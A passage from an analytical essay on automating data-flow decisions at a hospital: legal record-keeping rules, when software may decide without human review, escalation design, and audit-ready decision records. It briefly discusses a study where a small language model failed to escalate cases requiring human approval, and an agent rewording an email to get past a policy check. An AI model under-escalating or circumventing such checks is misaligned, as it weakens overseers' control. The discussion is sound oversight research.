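- If a Swiss company buys access, the hospital must have a contract that forbids it to sell or pass the data on to a country of concern, and must report known or suspected violations within 14 days.

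Exemptions cover some clinical investigations and federally funded research, so a real hospital would have to check those as well.

An enforcer that examines each request separately can miss when the threshold is crossed, because the rule adds up transactions between the same parties over 12 months. If one copy contains 6,000 patients' records and a second contains the records of 6,000 other patients, each is below 10,000 but together they reach 12,000. The enforcer needs a record of what it allowed earlier, and has to match recipients by their owners as well as by name.

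For restricted transactions, the organisation must verify data flows and log the types and volumes of data, the parties' identities and ownership, the end use and the method of transfer. These requirements come much closer to specifying a decision record than the AI Act's general logging article does. An independent auditor must examine the transactions and the compliance programme every year. The organisation must keep full records of transactions under the rule for at least ten years.

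### How long the law requires records to last

Several specialised laws also require records of data flows. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police forces to log when and why someone consulted or disclosed data and, as far as possible, who did so and who received the data. The UK had a similar rule, but the 2025 Act removed the duty to record the reason. This makes logging easier, but auditors will find it harder to tell whether access was proper if they know only who opened a file and when.

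| Law | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Register of processing, all data breaches, evidence of compliance | No fixed period; personal data only as long as necessary |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Consultation, disclosure and other operations on police data | No fixed period in the directive |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months |
| European Health Data Space, research rules from March 2029 | Access to secure environments for health data | At least one year |
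| California privacy rules | Consumers' requests | At least 24 months |
| California privacy rules | Risk assessments | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Certain disclosures of patients' data | Six years |
| 28 CFR Part 202 | Transactions and audit reports | At least ten years |

These periods can conflict with the GDPR, because a log that identifies patients or employees is personal data. A company active in both the EU and the US can't simply keep everything for ten years. Under the GDPR, a "legal obligation" is a ground for using personal data only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a company that keeps records to comply with American law would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest. Storing identities separately from the rest of the log can reduce the conflict.

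### Which unreviewed decisions the law allows

EU law forbids an organisation from making a solely automated decision with a significant effect unless one of the three exceptions applies, and from basing such a decision on health data without explicit consent or a suitable public-interest law. An automatic refusal to give a patient her own records will often be unlawful under these rules. The transactions that 28 CFR Part 202 prohibits, by contrast, would be unlawful even with a human reviewer.

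Credit decisions are the main example of automated decisions that the law allows with safeguards. In the EU, a lender can rely on explicit consent or argue that automation is necessary for the contract, and the applicant can then have a person reconsider a refusal. How strictly to read "necessary" remains disputed while the Omnibus is pending. The UK allows more of these decisions, and California generally requires an opt-out or a human appeal. All three allow software to decide first, with human review only if someone objects. That review is of little use to people who never learn that a decision about their data was made.

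The law gives much less guidance on whether a person must review the release of data when any harm would come later, as with the analyst's request. Copying the table doesn't deny the 12,000 patients anything, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Losing control over their cancer records is arguably a significant effect in itself, particularly if a company abroad receives them, but the Court has not decided such a case. The GDPR's rules on transfers abroad require a legal basis, such as an adequacy decision or standard contractual clauses, but they don't generally require a person to approve each transfer.

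People do have to examine the enforcer before the hospital uses it. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale use of health data, and the hospital must consult the authority if a high risk remains despite its safeguards. One assessment can cover a series of similar flows, and here it would have to address what "non-commercial" means.

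## When a decision without human review is appropriate

The law leaves most decisions about data flows to the organisation, so the hospital needs its own grounds for letting software decide. The usual argument has five premises:

1. More requests arrive than people can review properly.
2. Software can apply the rule without judgement.
3. The enforcer makes no more errors than a reviewer would.
4. Somebody can find the errors and undo them.
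5. Somebody remains answerable for the decisions.

If all five are true of a kind of request, human review adds cost and delay and achieves little. But all five are rarely true of everything one system handles. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes setting an AI agent's authority separately for each action, according to how reversible the action is, how serious an error would be and how sensitive the data are. The hospital can then allow its nightly billing copy without human review and still require review for the analyst's request.

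### More requests than people can review

Demand for genomic data already exceeds what committees can review by hand, according to *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*. The paper treats the resulting delay as an ethical problem, because keeping researchers from data they are allowed to use also keeps the public from benefiting.

But volume is partly a choice. An organisation can hire reviewers or start fewer data flows, and a company whose own design generates a million requests a day can't use that volume to justify leaving them unreviewed. Many committees in the survey by Lawson and colleagues don't have this problem, because they get only a few requests a month.

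Some data flows are too large for any realistic number of staff to review. A database may answer thousands of queries an hour, far more than anyone could read with care. This argument is good for database queries but weak for requests like the analyst's, which a hospital may get a few times a month. High volume also only shows that people can't review everything, not which requests can safely go without review.

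### Rules that software can apply without judgement

Finnish law lets an authority automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already settled the points that need it, according to PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office. PRH assesses in advance which factors allow automation and which prevent it. An officer handles any case that doesn't meet the conditions.

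Deciding whether a case is routine can itself take judgement. Two requests from the same company may both have "cancer research" as their stated purpose, although one project studies survival and the other studies which patients would pay for a new drug.

Under the Finnish approach, a person makes the judgement once for a whole class of cases, and the software only has to recognise the class. This works if checkable facts define the class, such as the number of records, the destination or the recipient's legal status, but not if the class depends on whether a use is "non-commercial". *Leveraging Algorithms* similarly describes yes-or-no conditions as best suited to automation, and proposes leaving to people any uses that are hard to express in machine-readable terms or might harm a community. The objection still partly holds, because the software will treat a request as routine if it is unusual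 in a way that no field records.

### Equal treatment and repeated mistakes

The published accuracy tests are too small, or too unlike the analyst's request, to show that an enforcer would decide it as well as a committee would. The experiments on reviewers suggest that matching a committee may not be a demanding standard. If both make many errors, the hospital should improve the process or release less data, rather than automate merely because the software is no worse.

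*Leveraging Algorithms* adds an argument from fairness, based on two conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. There must be an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. The patients' consent and the access agreements supply the standard. Software treats equivalent inputs equally, so two researchers with the same project get the same answer regardless of who is on the committee.

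This consistency is an advantage over committees, which have different voting rules and habits. But the software treats equal inputs equally, and a researcher who knows which terms bring approval will supply better inputs than one who doesn't. The first condition also fails if nobody has settled what the consent means, as with "non-commercial". And if the rule or its data are wrong, the software repeats the error in every similar case.

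A software defect in England affected far more patients than a clerk mislaying a form would have. Patients could object to the use of their health data for purposes beyond their own care. Doyle-Price (2018), then a health minister, told Parliament that 150,000 objections registered since March 2015 had never reached NHS Digital, the body that released data for research and clinical audit. The defect was in software from TPP, a supplier to family doctors. From April 2016 to June 2018, NHS Digital released these patients' data as if they had not objected.

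Human review of each release probably wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer would have had the same incomplete list of objections. Regularly comparing the number of objections that doctors recorded with the number that arrived would have been more useful. Errors with a single cause do more damage before anyone finds them, but they are easier to correct afterwards. In this case, one repair stopped all the errors and NHS Digital could write to every affected patient, whereas nobody could have traced 150,000 separate oversights by clerks.

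### Finding errors and undoing them

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires more human involvement when a decision's effects are harder to reverse. It sorts federal systems that make or support decisions about clients into four levels, from Level I, where the effects are usually reversible and brief, to Level IV, where they are usually irreversible and perpetual. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

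This is a sensible principle, but the scoring can weaken it. Departments determine the level with the secretariat's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), which assigns up to 169 points across six areas. The questions about impact, including reversibility, account for at most 52. A project with the full 52 points would still be at Level II if it scored no more than 32 in the other five areas. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. An enforcer for data flows should instead treat an unknown destination as foreign.

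The main objection to the premise is that nobody can take back data that someone else has copied. After the TPP error, NHS Digital could only promise to work with recipients to destroy the data "where possible". Wrongly allowed data flows also tend to go unnoticed.

The hospital can make a data flow easier to reverse before allowing it. It can answer the analyst's queries instead of sending the table, release a few hundred records first, or set access to expire. It can also hold a large export for a day so staff have time to notice a mistake.

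Such arrangements reduce the risk but don't remove it. For example, UK Biobank, which holds health data from about half a million volunteers, found in April 2026 that sellers on a Chinese shopping site were offering data it had made available to researchers at three academic institutions. One listing covered 500,000 people, according to Hallam (2026), in *UK*, a report for the broadcaster DW. The data didn't include names. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) states that someone had removed the data from the charity's cloud platform, in breach of the agreement with the researchers and their institutions.

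UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* says that Alibaba, the site's owner, quickly removed the listings and that the charity had been told there were no sales. That was partly luck, because a private sale might never have been discovered. Researchers had also accidentally posted UK Biobank data online. The Next Web reports that the charity sent the code-sharing site GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 to get such data removed.

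None of this supports automation, but it doesn't support relying on prior review either. The researchers had passed what UK Biobank calls a rigorous access review, and their institutions had signed contracts. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that oversight should continue after access is granted, in addition to the existing review. Whether or not a person reviews the decision, a hospital that sends out sensitive data needs a way to see what recipients do with it.

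### Somebody who answers for the decision

Patients know whom to blame if a committee approves a bad request, but responsibility for a software decision can be divided between the organisation that runs the software, the supplier, and whoever entered the data. NHS Digital apologised for the lost objections but attributed them to TPP's coding error, while TPP apologised for "its role". Both statements may be fair, but they leave a patient unsure who should have noticed the error.

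An organisation can make one person responsible for each automated rule in advance. The Canadian directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another named person, responsible. A Level III system also needs approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

In Finland, an authority issues a separate decision to introduce each automated procedure. This decision gives the grounds and the applicable laws, according to *Automated decision-making*, a guide from the Legal Register Centre, a justice agency. The Centre also tells people when software has resolved their case, and they can ask for a review of an automated refusal.

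The person named as responsible for the system needs the power to stop it and must get reports of its errors. Otherwise, the hospital has only chosen someone to blame. Human review can also weaken responsibility, because when five committee members vote on a request, each can feel that the others decided it.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose the hospital gets 1,000 requests a year and has measured the error rates of its software and its reviewers. All the figures in this comparison are invented. The software wrongly allows 0.5% of all requests and wrongly denies 5%. Reviewers wrongly allow 0.2% and wrongly deny 3%. A wrong denial costs €200 in lost time, and each review costs €40.

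| Per 1,000 requests | Software alone | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong allows | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong denies | 50 | 30 |
| Cost of wrong denies | €10,000 | €6,000 |
| Cost of reviews | €0 | €40,000 |
| Total without wrong allows | €10,000 | €46,000 |

Let *W* be the cost of one wrong allow. The software is cheaper if

10,000 + 5*W* < 46,000 + 2*W*

Subtracting 10,000 and 2*W* from both sides gives 3*W* < 36,000, so the software is cheaper only if a wrong allow costs less than €12,000. Review would cost the hospital a net €36,000 and prevent three wrong allows.

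The result depends heavily on how many wrong allows the reviewers prevent. If they wrongly allowed four requests instead of two, they would prevent only one, and the threshold would rise to €36,000. If they prevented none, the software would be cheaper however much a wrong allow cost. A hospital won't know how many its reviewers prevent unless it has planted test requests.

The hospital can also review only some of the requests. Suppose all three preventable wrong allows are among the 100 requests that involve a company or a foreign destination. Reviewing only those 100 costs €4,000 and prevents the same three errors. This is worthwhile if a wrong allow costs more than about €1,333, even if the reviewers correct no wrong denies. A simple rule about which requests to review can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the software's accuracy.

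### What the averages hide

An average cost can hide a rare but very large loss. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrongly allowed requests cost €1,000 each and the other costs €1 million. The average is €10,990, which is below the threshold, so by this calculation software should decide every request. But no payment restores the privacy of patients whose records are circulating online, so the €1 million figure may be little more than a guess. It is better to separate the requests that could cause this kind of harm and decide on other grounds whether they need human review.

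The calculation also treats errors as if they were scattered. A wrong-allow rate of 0.5% could mean about five unrelated mistakes every year. It could also mean that a faulty rule lets through 100 forbidden requests in one year out of 20 and nothing goes wrong in the other 19. The average is the same, but a test in one of those 19 years would find no errors. The hospital could limit the damage by capping how many records one rule may release in a week before somebody looks at it.

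The people harmed by errors often aren't the people who save money. The hospital keeps the €40 for each review it skips, while patients bear most of the harm from a wrong allow. For the table of 12,000 patients, the €12,000 threshold comes to one euro per patient. If the hospital counted only its own legal and administrative costs, the total might well stay below that threshold. It should include the patients' losses, but even a complete calculation wouldn't show that the patients accept the risk. They agreed to cancer research, but nobody asked them about the software. The patients in the TPP case had explicitly refused.

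### Four hard cases

An emergency disclosure to a doctor justifies an automatic decision even when there is only one request. Suppose an unconscious man arrives at a hospital at three in the morning, and the doctor requests his medication list from another hospital. Wrongly denying the request could kill him, while wrongly allowing it would show one patient's list to one doctor. Comparing the harm of the two errors leaves out the time spent waiting for an answer, which outweighs everything else in this case.

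The software can allow a doctor's emergency request for a patient's record if it can confirm that the doctor is on duty and the patient has been admitted. If it can't, it should connect the doctor to a person on call and never refuse on its own. This is one of the few data flows for which it makes sense to allow access when the software itself fails. Someone will eventually misuse emergency access to read a neighbour's record, so a person should examine each use afterwards, and the hospital should inform the patient.

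The drug company has permission to use the table for a survival study and now wants to use it to set the price of a new drug. Nobody considered this new purpose when approving the study, so the software has no earlier decision to apply. The request should go to the committee.

Detecting a new purpose is much harder for the software, because the company may honestly describe both projects as cancer research. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) lists as an open question how to specify and enforce limits that need contextual judgement, such as whether an action still serves a system's purpose. The hospital can avoid part of the problem by asking what the project will produce and escalating any combination of recipient, purpose and product that the committee hasn't approved before. The committee's decision shouldn't become the rule for later requests unless somebody has judged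 that the case was typical.

A research group wants to put a table of a hospital's patient data on a public website. Once strangers have downloaded it, the hospital can't ask them all to delete it, and better re-identification methods could later expose patients who seem anonymous today. The hospital publishes the dataset only once, so volume is no reason to skip review, and a few hours of review is a small burden compared with the possible harm. Ang and colleagues list the public release of sensitive information among the actions for which human approval is most appropriate.

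The review may still miss something, so the hospital should also have a specialist try to re-identify patients before publication. After publication, human review of each download would be pointless, because anyone refused could get a copy elsewhere.

Suppose a doctoral student at a small university requests data that the policy permits, but the software can't verify the university and refuses, and the student has no way to appeal. In the cost comparison, this error counts as €200, but the student may lose a year or abandon the thesis. *Leveraging Algorithms* mentions applicants without institutional credentials, such as citizen scientists, as cases that deserve human attention.

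Without an appeal, the hospital may never learn of the mistake, and the next student from that university will get the same refusal. The hospital will also underestimate its rate of wrong refusals, because people who give up don't complain. An appeal to a person, like the one in Finland, helps the student and shows the hospital where its rule is wrong. Some people won't appeal, so staff should also read a sample of refusals.

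### When to allow, deny or escalate

These cases suggest different conditions for the possible answers. The hospital can reasonably let software allow a data flow if all of these are true:

- People have approved a rule for this kind of request, and the rule depends on facts that the hospital can check for itself.
- The hospital has tested the rule for both kinds of error, and the expected harm from wrong allows, including harm to patients, is smaller than the cost of reviewing the requests.
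- The hospital can stop the flow and contain a mistake, for example because the data stay in an environment it controls.
- A named person is responsible for the rule, checks a sample of decisions and can suspend it.

The emergency request is an exception to the condition about containing a mistake, because in an emergency the refusal is the decision that can't be undone. A decision to "allow with conditions" must meet the same tests, and the enforcement point must be able to enforce those conditions.

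Automatic denial needs less justification than automatic approval, because a wrong denial usually causes only delay. It is reasonable if the request lacks a specific requirement, such as ethics approval, or is clearly prohibited. The requester must be told the reason and be able to reach a person, and the delay must not seriously harm anyone. A person must still review any refusal to give patients their own records.

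Other requests should go to a person, including those with a disputed term, an unfamiliar purpose or recipient, conflicting rules, or irreversible consequences. The software also has to assess related requests together.

Reviewers need enough time to handle the requests escalated to them. If too many arrive, the hospital can hire reviewers, clarify its rules, or let requests wait longer. Quietly raising the thresholds to shorten the queue would let through requests that the hospital had wanted people to see. The hospital can, however, remove a checkpoint that has proved useless. Ang and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors each checkpoint finds and how much time it takes, and simplifying those that add work without finding problems.

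Under these conditions the analyst's request goes to the committee, because the meaning of "non-commercial" is in dispute and the company would hold its own copy abroad. An automatic denial based on that term would also be wrong, because it would settle the dispute against the company without anyone considering it. But if the analyst had forgotten to attach the ethics approval, the software could refuse the request immediately and give the reason.

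The committee might decide to let companies run analyses inside the hospital's own environment if they publish the results and claim no patents. The hospital could turn this decision into a rule, test it, and then let software approve requests that clearly fit. A person would still need to review requests to take a copy of the data away.

### Who decides to escalate

Luo and Leon-Garcia describe three ways a request can reach a person in a system of AI agents. The system's specification can require review for certain actions, an agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, or the component that coordinates the agents can call for review after an unusual pattern. An agent's request for help depends on a model's judgement at the time, unlike a requirement in the specification.

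*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested how reliably a language model escalates decisions to a human. A contact-centre company supplied 166 synthetic profiles of new employees and checked them for realism. For each profile, the model chose one of three levels of control: standard, enhanced, or mandatory human approval. Company policy required human approval for managers and contractors with high data access, who accounted for 43 of the profiles.

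Qwen2.5, a small open model, rated all 43 profiles that needed approval as "enhanced", meaning elevated risk, but never requested the mandatory approval. Its accuracy on whether a profile needed approval was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles didn't need it. A program that never requested approval would have scored the same, so an organisation that looked only at accuracy could have missed the failure.

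The researchers then added a fixed rule outside the model. It calculates the minimum level of control from the employee's data, and the system applies whichever is stricter, the model's choice or the minimum:

final level = max(model's choice, minimum required by policy)

If several policies apply, the strictest minimum counts. With this rule, all 43 profiles that needed approval went to a person. Another small model, Llama 3.1, instead sent too many profiles to a person. Without the rule, all 43 reached a person, two of them only because the system fell back on fixed policy when the model's output was unusable, but so did 10 profiles that didn't need approval. With the rule, there were still eight such cases, since a minimum can make a decision stricter but never more lenient.

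The study shows that a model can describe a risk correctly and still not take the step the organisation expects in response. It doesn't show that language models ignore escalation rules, because Qwen2.5 wasn't given the company's policy in the prompt. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The fixed rule was certain to get a perfect result, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge, because the rule and the correct answers came from the same policy.

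The hospital doesn't need a model for mandatory approvals. A fixed rule can send every copy request to the committee if the recipient is a company or the destination is abroad, provided the rule reads the destination from the copy job itself. A model can still help detect other reasons for concern, such as a project description that mentions a product launch. It may escalate additional requests to the committee, but it may not cancel an escalation.

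The method needs some adjustment for data flows. Pacella and colleagues could rank their options from least to most cautious, but denial has no fixed place in such a ranking, because it is the most cautious answer for the analyst's copy and the most dangerous one for the unconscious patient. The hospital should therefore set minimums for sending requests to a person and write separate rules for what the software may refuse.

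People affected by a decision should also be able to escalate it. A researcher could appeal a refusal, and a patient who learns of a data flow could ask for a person to examine it. But requesters shouldn't be able to choose the automatic route. According to NPR, product teams at Meta largely could. The hospital would be leaving the decision to the person with the most to gain from it if the analyst could avoid the committee by ticking a box marked "routine".

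## What the record of a policy decision must contain

A decision record is the log entry that describes one policy decision. An auditor may want to use it to learn what happened, derive the decision again, learn why it was made, or find out who was responsible. A log that serves one of these purposes well can be useless for another.

Suppose the hospital's software had allowed the analyst's copy, and an auditor looks into it a year later. The cloud provider's transfer log gives the time, the number of rows and the region, so the auditor knows what happened. But the log contains nothing about the policy, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone had permitted the copy. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, makes the same distinction between execution logs, which can confirm that something occurred, and decision records, which can establish whether it was authorised.

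The auditor can derive the decision again only with the inputs and the policy as they stood at the time. Replaying a decision made by fixed rules also shows which rule led to the answer, but replaying one made by a language model may show only that the model gives the same answer twice. Neither replay shows why the hospital reads "non-commercial" to include a joint study with a company. A log line such as "denied: no ethics approval" gives the reason, but nobody can check the decision if the hospital kept neither the request nor the documents.

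A log often names only the account that ran the job, which makes it easy to lose track of who is responsible. The US standards agency NIST has a design principle, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), that systems should make it possible to trace actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". Here that is the analyst and, through the analyst, the drug company. The definition of traceability in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the people behind the design choices, who in the hospital are whoever approved the rule and whoever chose the labels.

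### Five conditions for a finding

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs before reaching a finding about an AI agent. Their five dimensions fit an automated enforcer too:

- Action recoverability: the auditor can tell what happened. "Copy request, allowed" isn't enough without the table and the recipient.
- Lifecycle coverage: the log includes the steps around the action, such as refusals, retries and approvals.
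- Policy checkability: the log contains the facts that the policy depends on.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can follow the chain from the software that acted back to the person who started it.
- Evidence integrity: the auditor can trust that nobody has altered the log, which takes safeguards of its own.

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each action that appears. If the hospital logs all 1,000 copies in a month but keeps only two of the eight fields an auditor needs for each, coverage is 100% but fidelity is 25%, so counting the entries would not reveal the missing fields.

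The log should cover a request's whole lifecycle. For example, an agent might try to send an email, be stopped by a policy check, change the text and get a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell a clean approval from a successful attempt to get around the policy. The same problem arises when an analyst rewords a project description until the software allows it. The log should therefore include refused and escalated requests, as *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) recommends, and it should link requests for the same table to each other. It should also state "override: none" when nobody overrode a decision, because an empty field could mean either that there was no override or that nobody recorded it.

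The evidence behind the framework is limited. Nian and colleagues tested parts of it with their own tools, but haven't yet audited all five dimensions on one working system. They found that a tool that checks each of an agent's actions in advance and records it in full added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to leave fields out of the record.

### When nobody can check a rule

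In this framework, checking a rule against the log has three possible results: complied, violated and undecidable. Undecidable means the log lacks the information needed to tell whether the rule was followed.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a field required by a rule is missing from every log entry that bears on the rule, the finding is undecidable, however many entries there are. The proof is that an auditor can decide only if the entries together supply every required field. The researchers admit that this isn't a deep result, but it means that omitting one field from the log's format can make a whole class of policies uncheckable.

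Suppose the hospital logs the requester, table, time and answer for 40,000 copies a year, but not the destination. Nobody can then check whether the hospital kept its promise to some patients that their data would stay in the country, or whether it followed its rules that foreign copies go to the committee and that transfers abroad require an agreement. If the hospital starts recording destinations next year, that still won't make it possible to check this year's copies.

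The proposition is slightly too strong if *F* includes everything a rule mentions. Suppose a rule requires both an ethics approval and a domestic destination. A record that proves the approval was missing also proves a violation, even if the destination is unknown. The unknown destination only prevents a finding that the hospital complied. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up to the framework, allows for this asymmetry when judging claims about many actions. One proven exception contradicts the claim that every copy met the policy, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every copy.

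An undecidable finding shouldn't count as a violation. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a company loses an hour of its server's permission log. No surviving record shows permission for an email from that hour, but the permission may have existed. The researchers would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

Even when a record leaves a case undecidable, an auditor can often settle part of it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm that can check the disclosure rules in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, against incomplete logs. It checks as much of a policy as the log permits and returns the rest as a smaller policy, to check when more information arrives. For the hospital, the result might be that the ethics approval and the transfer agreement are in order, and only whether the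 study is non-commercial remains open. Adding fields to the record might not settle that question, because people may dispute what "non-commercial" means. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that software can check, which excludes disputed terms.

### Six questions for two kinds of log

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares a full decision record with an ordinary log from admission control, where software receives one proposal, accepts or rejects it, and logs the result. Brain API is a design for software that receives a goal, lists possible ways to reach it, removes those that the policy forbids and picks the best of the rest. Its records include the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them.

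The test used public policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of computers. Chernov took ten decisions and determined which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone:

| Auditor's question | Full decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
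| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again? | Yes | No |

The full record contained the answers to all six questions, and the admission log contained the answers to two. Chernov designed Brain API, chose the questions and ran the test, and the choice of questions affects the result. Three of the four questions that couldn't be answered from the admission log are about a choice between options, and admission control never receives more than one option.

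The derivation succeeded for all ten decisions, but it checked less than a replay does. It confirmed that the software had picked the highest-ranked option among those marked as passing the policy. It didn't rerun the rules, so it would also have succeeded if a rule had wrongly passed an option.

None of the six questions is about who was responsible. The prototype also got full marks even though its records left out the circumstances at the time of the decision and mentioned the policy version only in the text of a violation message. The score shows that recording rejected options is useful, but not that the record is complete.

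The record of a decision about a data flow should show which alternatives were evaluated. If a hospital's software denies a request to copy data abroad, the record should show whether the software evaluated access inside the hospital's own environment instead. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the denial was stricter than it had to be.

### Decision provenance

The idea of such records is older than AI agents. Scientists have long recorded the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and how each step changed it, so that others can reproduce a result. In 2018 Singh and colleagues proposed decision provenance, which applies the same methods to decisions by recording the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision and its effects. Organisations that share personal data would each record when they shared it, who sent and received it, on what basis and under which conditions.

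Replaying a decision requires more detail about the rules. *Faramesh* calls a record complete if someone can use it to re-evaluate the authorisation with identical inputs and to verify that nobody has altered the decision or its place in the sequence. They must be able to do both without access to the agent's reasoning or the systems that carried out the action. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* points out that the record has to preserve only the facts the decision depended on, not the state of the whole outside world.

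Singh and colleagues also distinguish two ways to capture provenance. Disclosed provenance is what programmers have written an application to report. Observed provenance is what the underlying platform can record about data flows, whether or not the application reports them. Observation misses less but can produce an enormous number of records. The hospital needs both, because its platform can record where a table goes but not why the analyst wants it.

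There is less evidence about how such records fail in practice. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation software, notes that earlier work specifies what should be traceable but does not identify where provenance breaks down in a large working recommender.

### Fields for a data flow

General-purpose lists of fields are a weak basis for auditing data flows. A hospital could completely fill in either of the two lists described here and still not know where its data went. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a minimal record for any kind of event, with an identifier, actor, policy version, time, digital fingerprint and a few other fields, and leaves the subject matter to extensions. Zhao and colleagues examined a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum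 audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

A decision record for a data flow needs at least these fields:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Request, including the exact data and destination | What did someone ask to move, and where? |
| Requester and delegation | Who asked, and on whose behalf? |
| Data labels and their source | What did the enforcer know about the data, and who supplied it? |
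| Declared purpose | What did the requester say the data were for? |
| Policy version | Which rules applied at that moment? |
| Result of every rule | Why did the enforcer give this answer? |
| Answer and conditions | What did the decision permit, and within what limits? |
| Escalation or override | Did a person decide or change the answer, and why? |
| Outcome | Did the data actually move? |

If a language model took part, the record should also point to the matching model invocation record.

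The delegation field should list every link in the chain. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third-party tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records only the second agent, so the auditor can't see who started the task.

The hospital has to preserve the labels and policy text it used for each decision. Suppose it allows a company's request for a table labelled NCU (non-commercial use), and next month someone changes the label to NPU (not-for-profit organisations only). If the record only points to the table's current labels, the earlier decision will look like an error. A policy version number is useful only if the hospital keeps the text of that version.

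The record should include the result of every rule, including those that passed and those that the software couldn't evaluate. Programmers who write log messages by hand may change a rule and forget to update its message. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this by generating the decision logic and the log structure from the same source file, so the log can't describe a different set of rules from the one that ran.

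An approval has to specify what the person approved. In another case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the server that issues permissions has no permission covering that email. The click proves only that someone confirmed something in the agent's interface. The company's policy required a permission that named the recipient and contained the attachment's digital fingerprint. The hospital's committee could likewise approve a particular version of a table. If it approved 38 columns and the company received 52, a field that read "approved: yes" would not show the difference.

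The record should take the outcome from the enforcement point, because an allowed copy can fail and a blocked one can still go through. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each component responsible for enforcing a decision adds to the record whether it did so.

### The hospital's record

Suppose the software sends the analyst's request to the committee, which allows the study only inside the hospital's secure environment. Three components each write a part of the record:

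```
DECISION RECORD D-48113

POLICY DECISION POINT, 2026-11-16 09:42:07 UTC
  Request:      copy table onc_03, version 14
                12,000 patients, one row each, 38 columns
  Destination:  cloud region 7, abroad (read from the copy job)
  Requester:    copy service, for analyst 17,
                for the drug company (agreement C-52)
  Labels:       DS (cancer), NCU (non-commercial use)
                source: consent form 2, translated by archivist 4
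  Purpose:      non-commercial survival study
                source: declared by analyst 17
  Documents:    ethics approval E-88, transfer agreement T-31
  Policy:       export rules 3.2, approved by research director
  Rules:        1 ethics approval present     passed
                2 purpose fits DS             passed
                3 purpose fits NCU            undecided, disputed term
                4 recipient is a company      send to a person
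                5 destination is abroad       send to a person
                6 transfer agreement present  passed
  Answer:       send to a person; hold the copy
  Model call:   none
  Earlier requests for this table: none

COMMITTEE SYSTEM, 2026-11-30 15:10:22 UTC
  Reviewers:    data access committee, 4 for, 1 against
  Material:     consent form 2, project description, rule results
  Answer:       allow with conditions
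  Covers:       onc_03 version 14, analyst 17, survival study
  Conditions:   secure environment only; publish the results;
                no patents; access ends 2027-05-31
  Reason:       non-commercial if the results are public and
                unpatented; no control over a copy abroad
  Override:     none

ENFORCEMENT POINT, 2026-12-01 08:30:41 UTC
  Region 7:            blocked, 0 rows sent
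  Secure environment:  12,000 rows loaded
```

An auditor could use this record to answer the following questions.

*Did the records leave the country?* They did not leave through this request. The enforcement point blocked the copy to region 7 and loaded the table into the secure environment. The record can't rule out a copy by some other route.

An auditor can replay the software's decision, though not the committee's vote. The software would give the same answer again if the auditor used the same inputs and version 3.2 of the rules. Rules 4 and 5 would each send the request to a person, whatever happened with rule 3. If the hospital later adopts a version that lets software approve such studies, a replay under the new rules may give a different answer, but this wouldn't make the old one wrong.

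The software left the decision about the company's access to people because of a disputed term, a corporate recipient and a foreign destination. The committee granted access, reasoning that the study was non-commercial as long as the results were public and unpatented. The auditor can compare this reasoning with the consent form, but can't know whether it actually persuaded each member.

The record must state who was responsible for each part of the decision: the committee for the release, the research director for the rules, archivist 4 for the labels, and analyst 17 and the company for the stated purpose. If the release turns out to be wrong, these entries help the auditor tell a mistranslated consent form from a misleading application.

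The record is not enough to determine whether the company has kept to the conditions. The enforcement point can confirm that the data went only to the secure environment, but publication and patents come later, so the hospital would have to search journals and patent registers and log what it finds.

### Sound decisions from false inputs

A record can show that a decision followed from its inputs without showing that the inputs were true. Chen and colleagues give the example of a classifier meant to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model break its rules. If the classifier gives a real attempt a score of only 0.05, the log will show that the decision followed correctly from the score, but the decision will be wrong.

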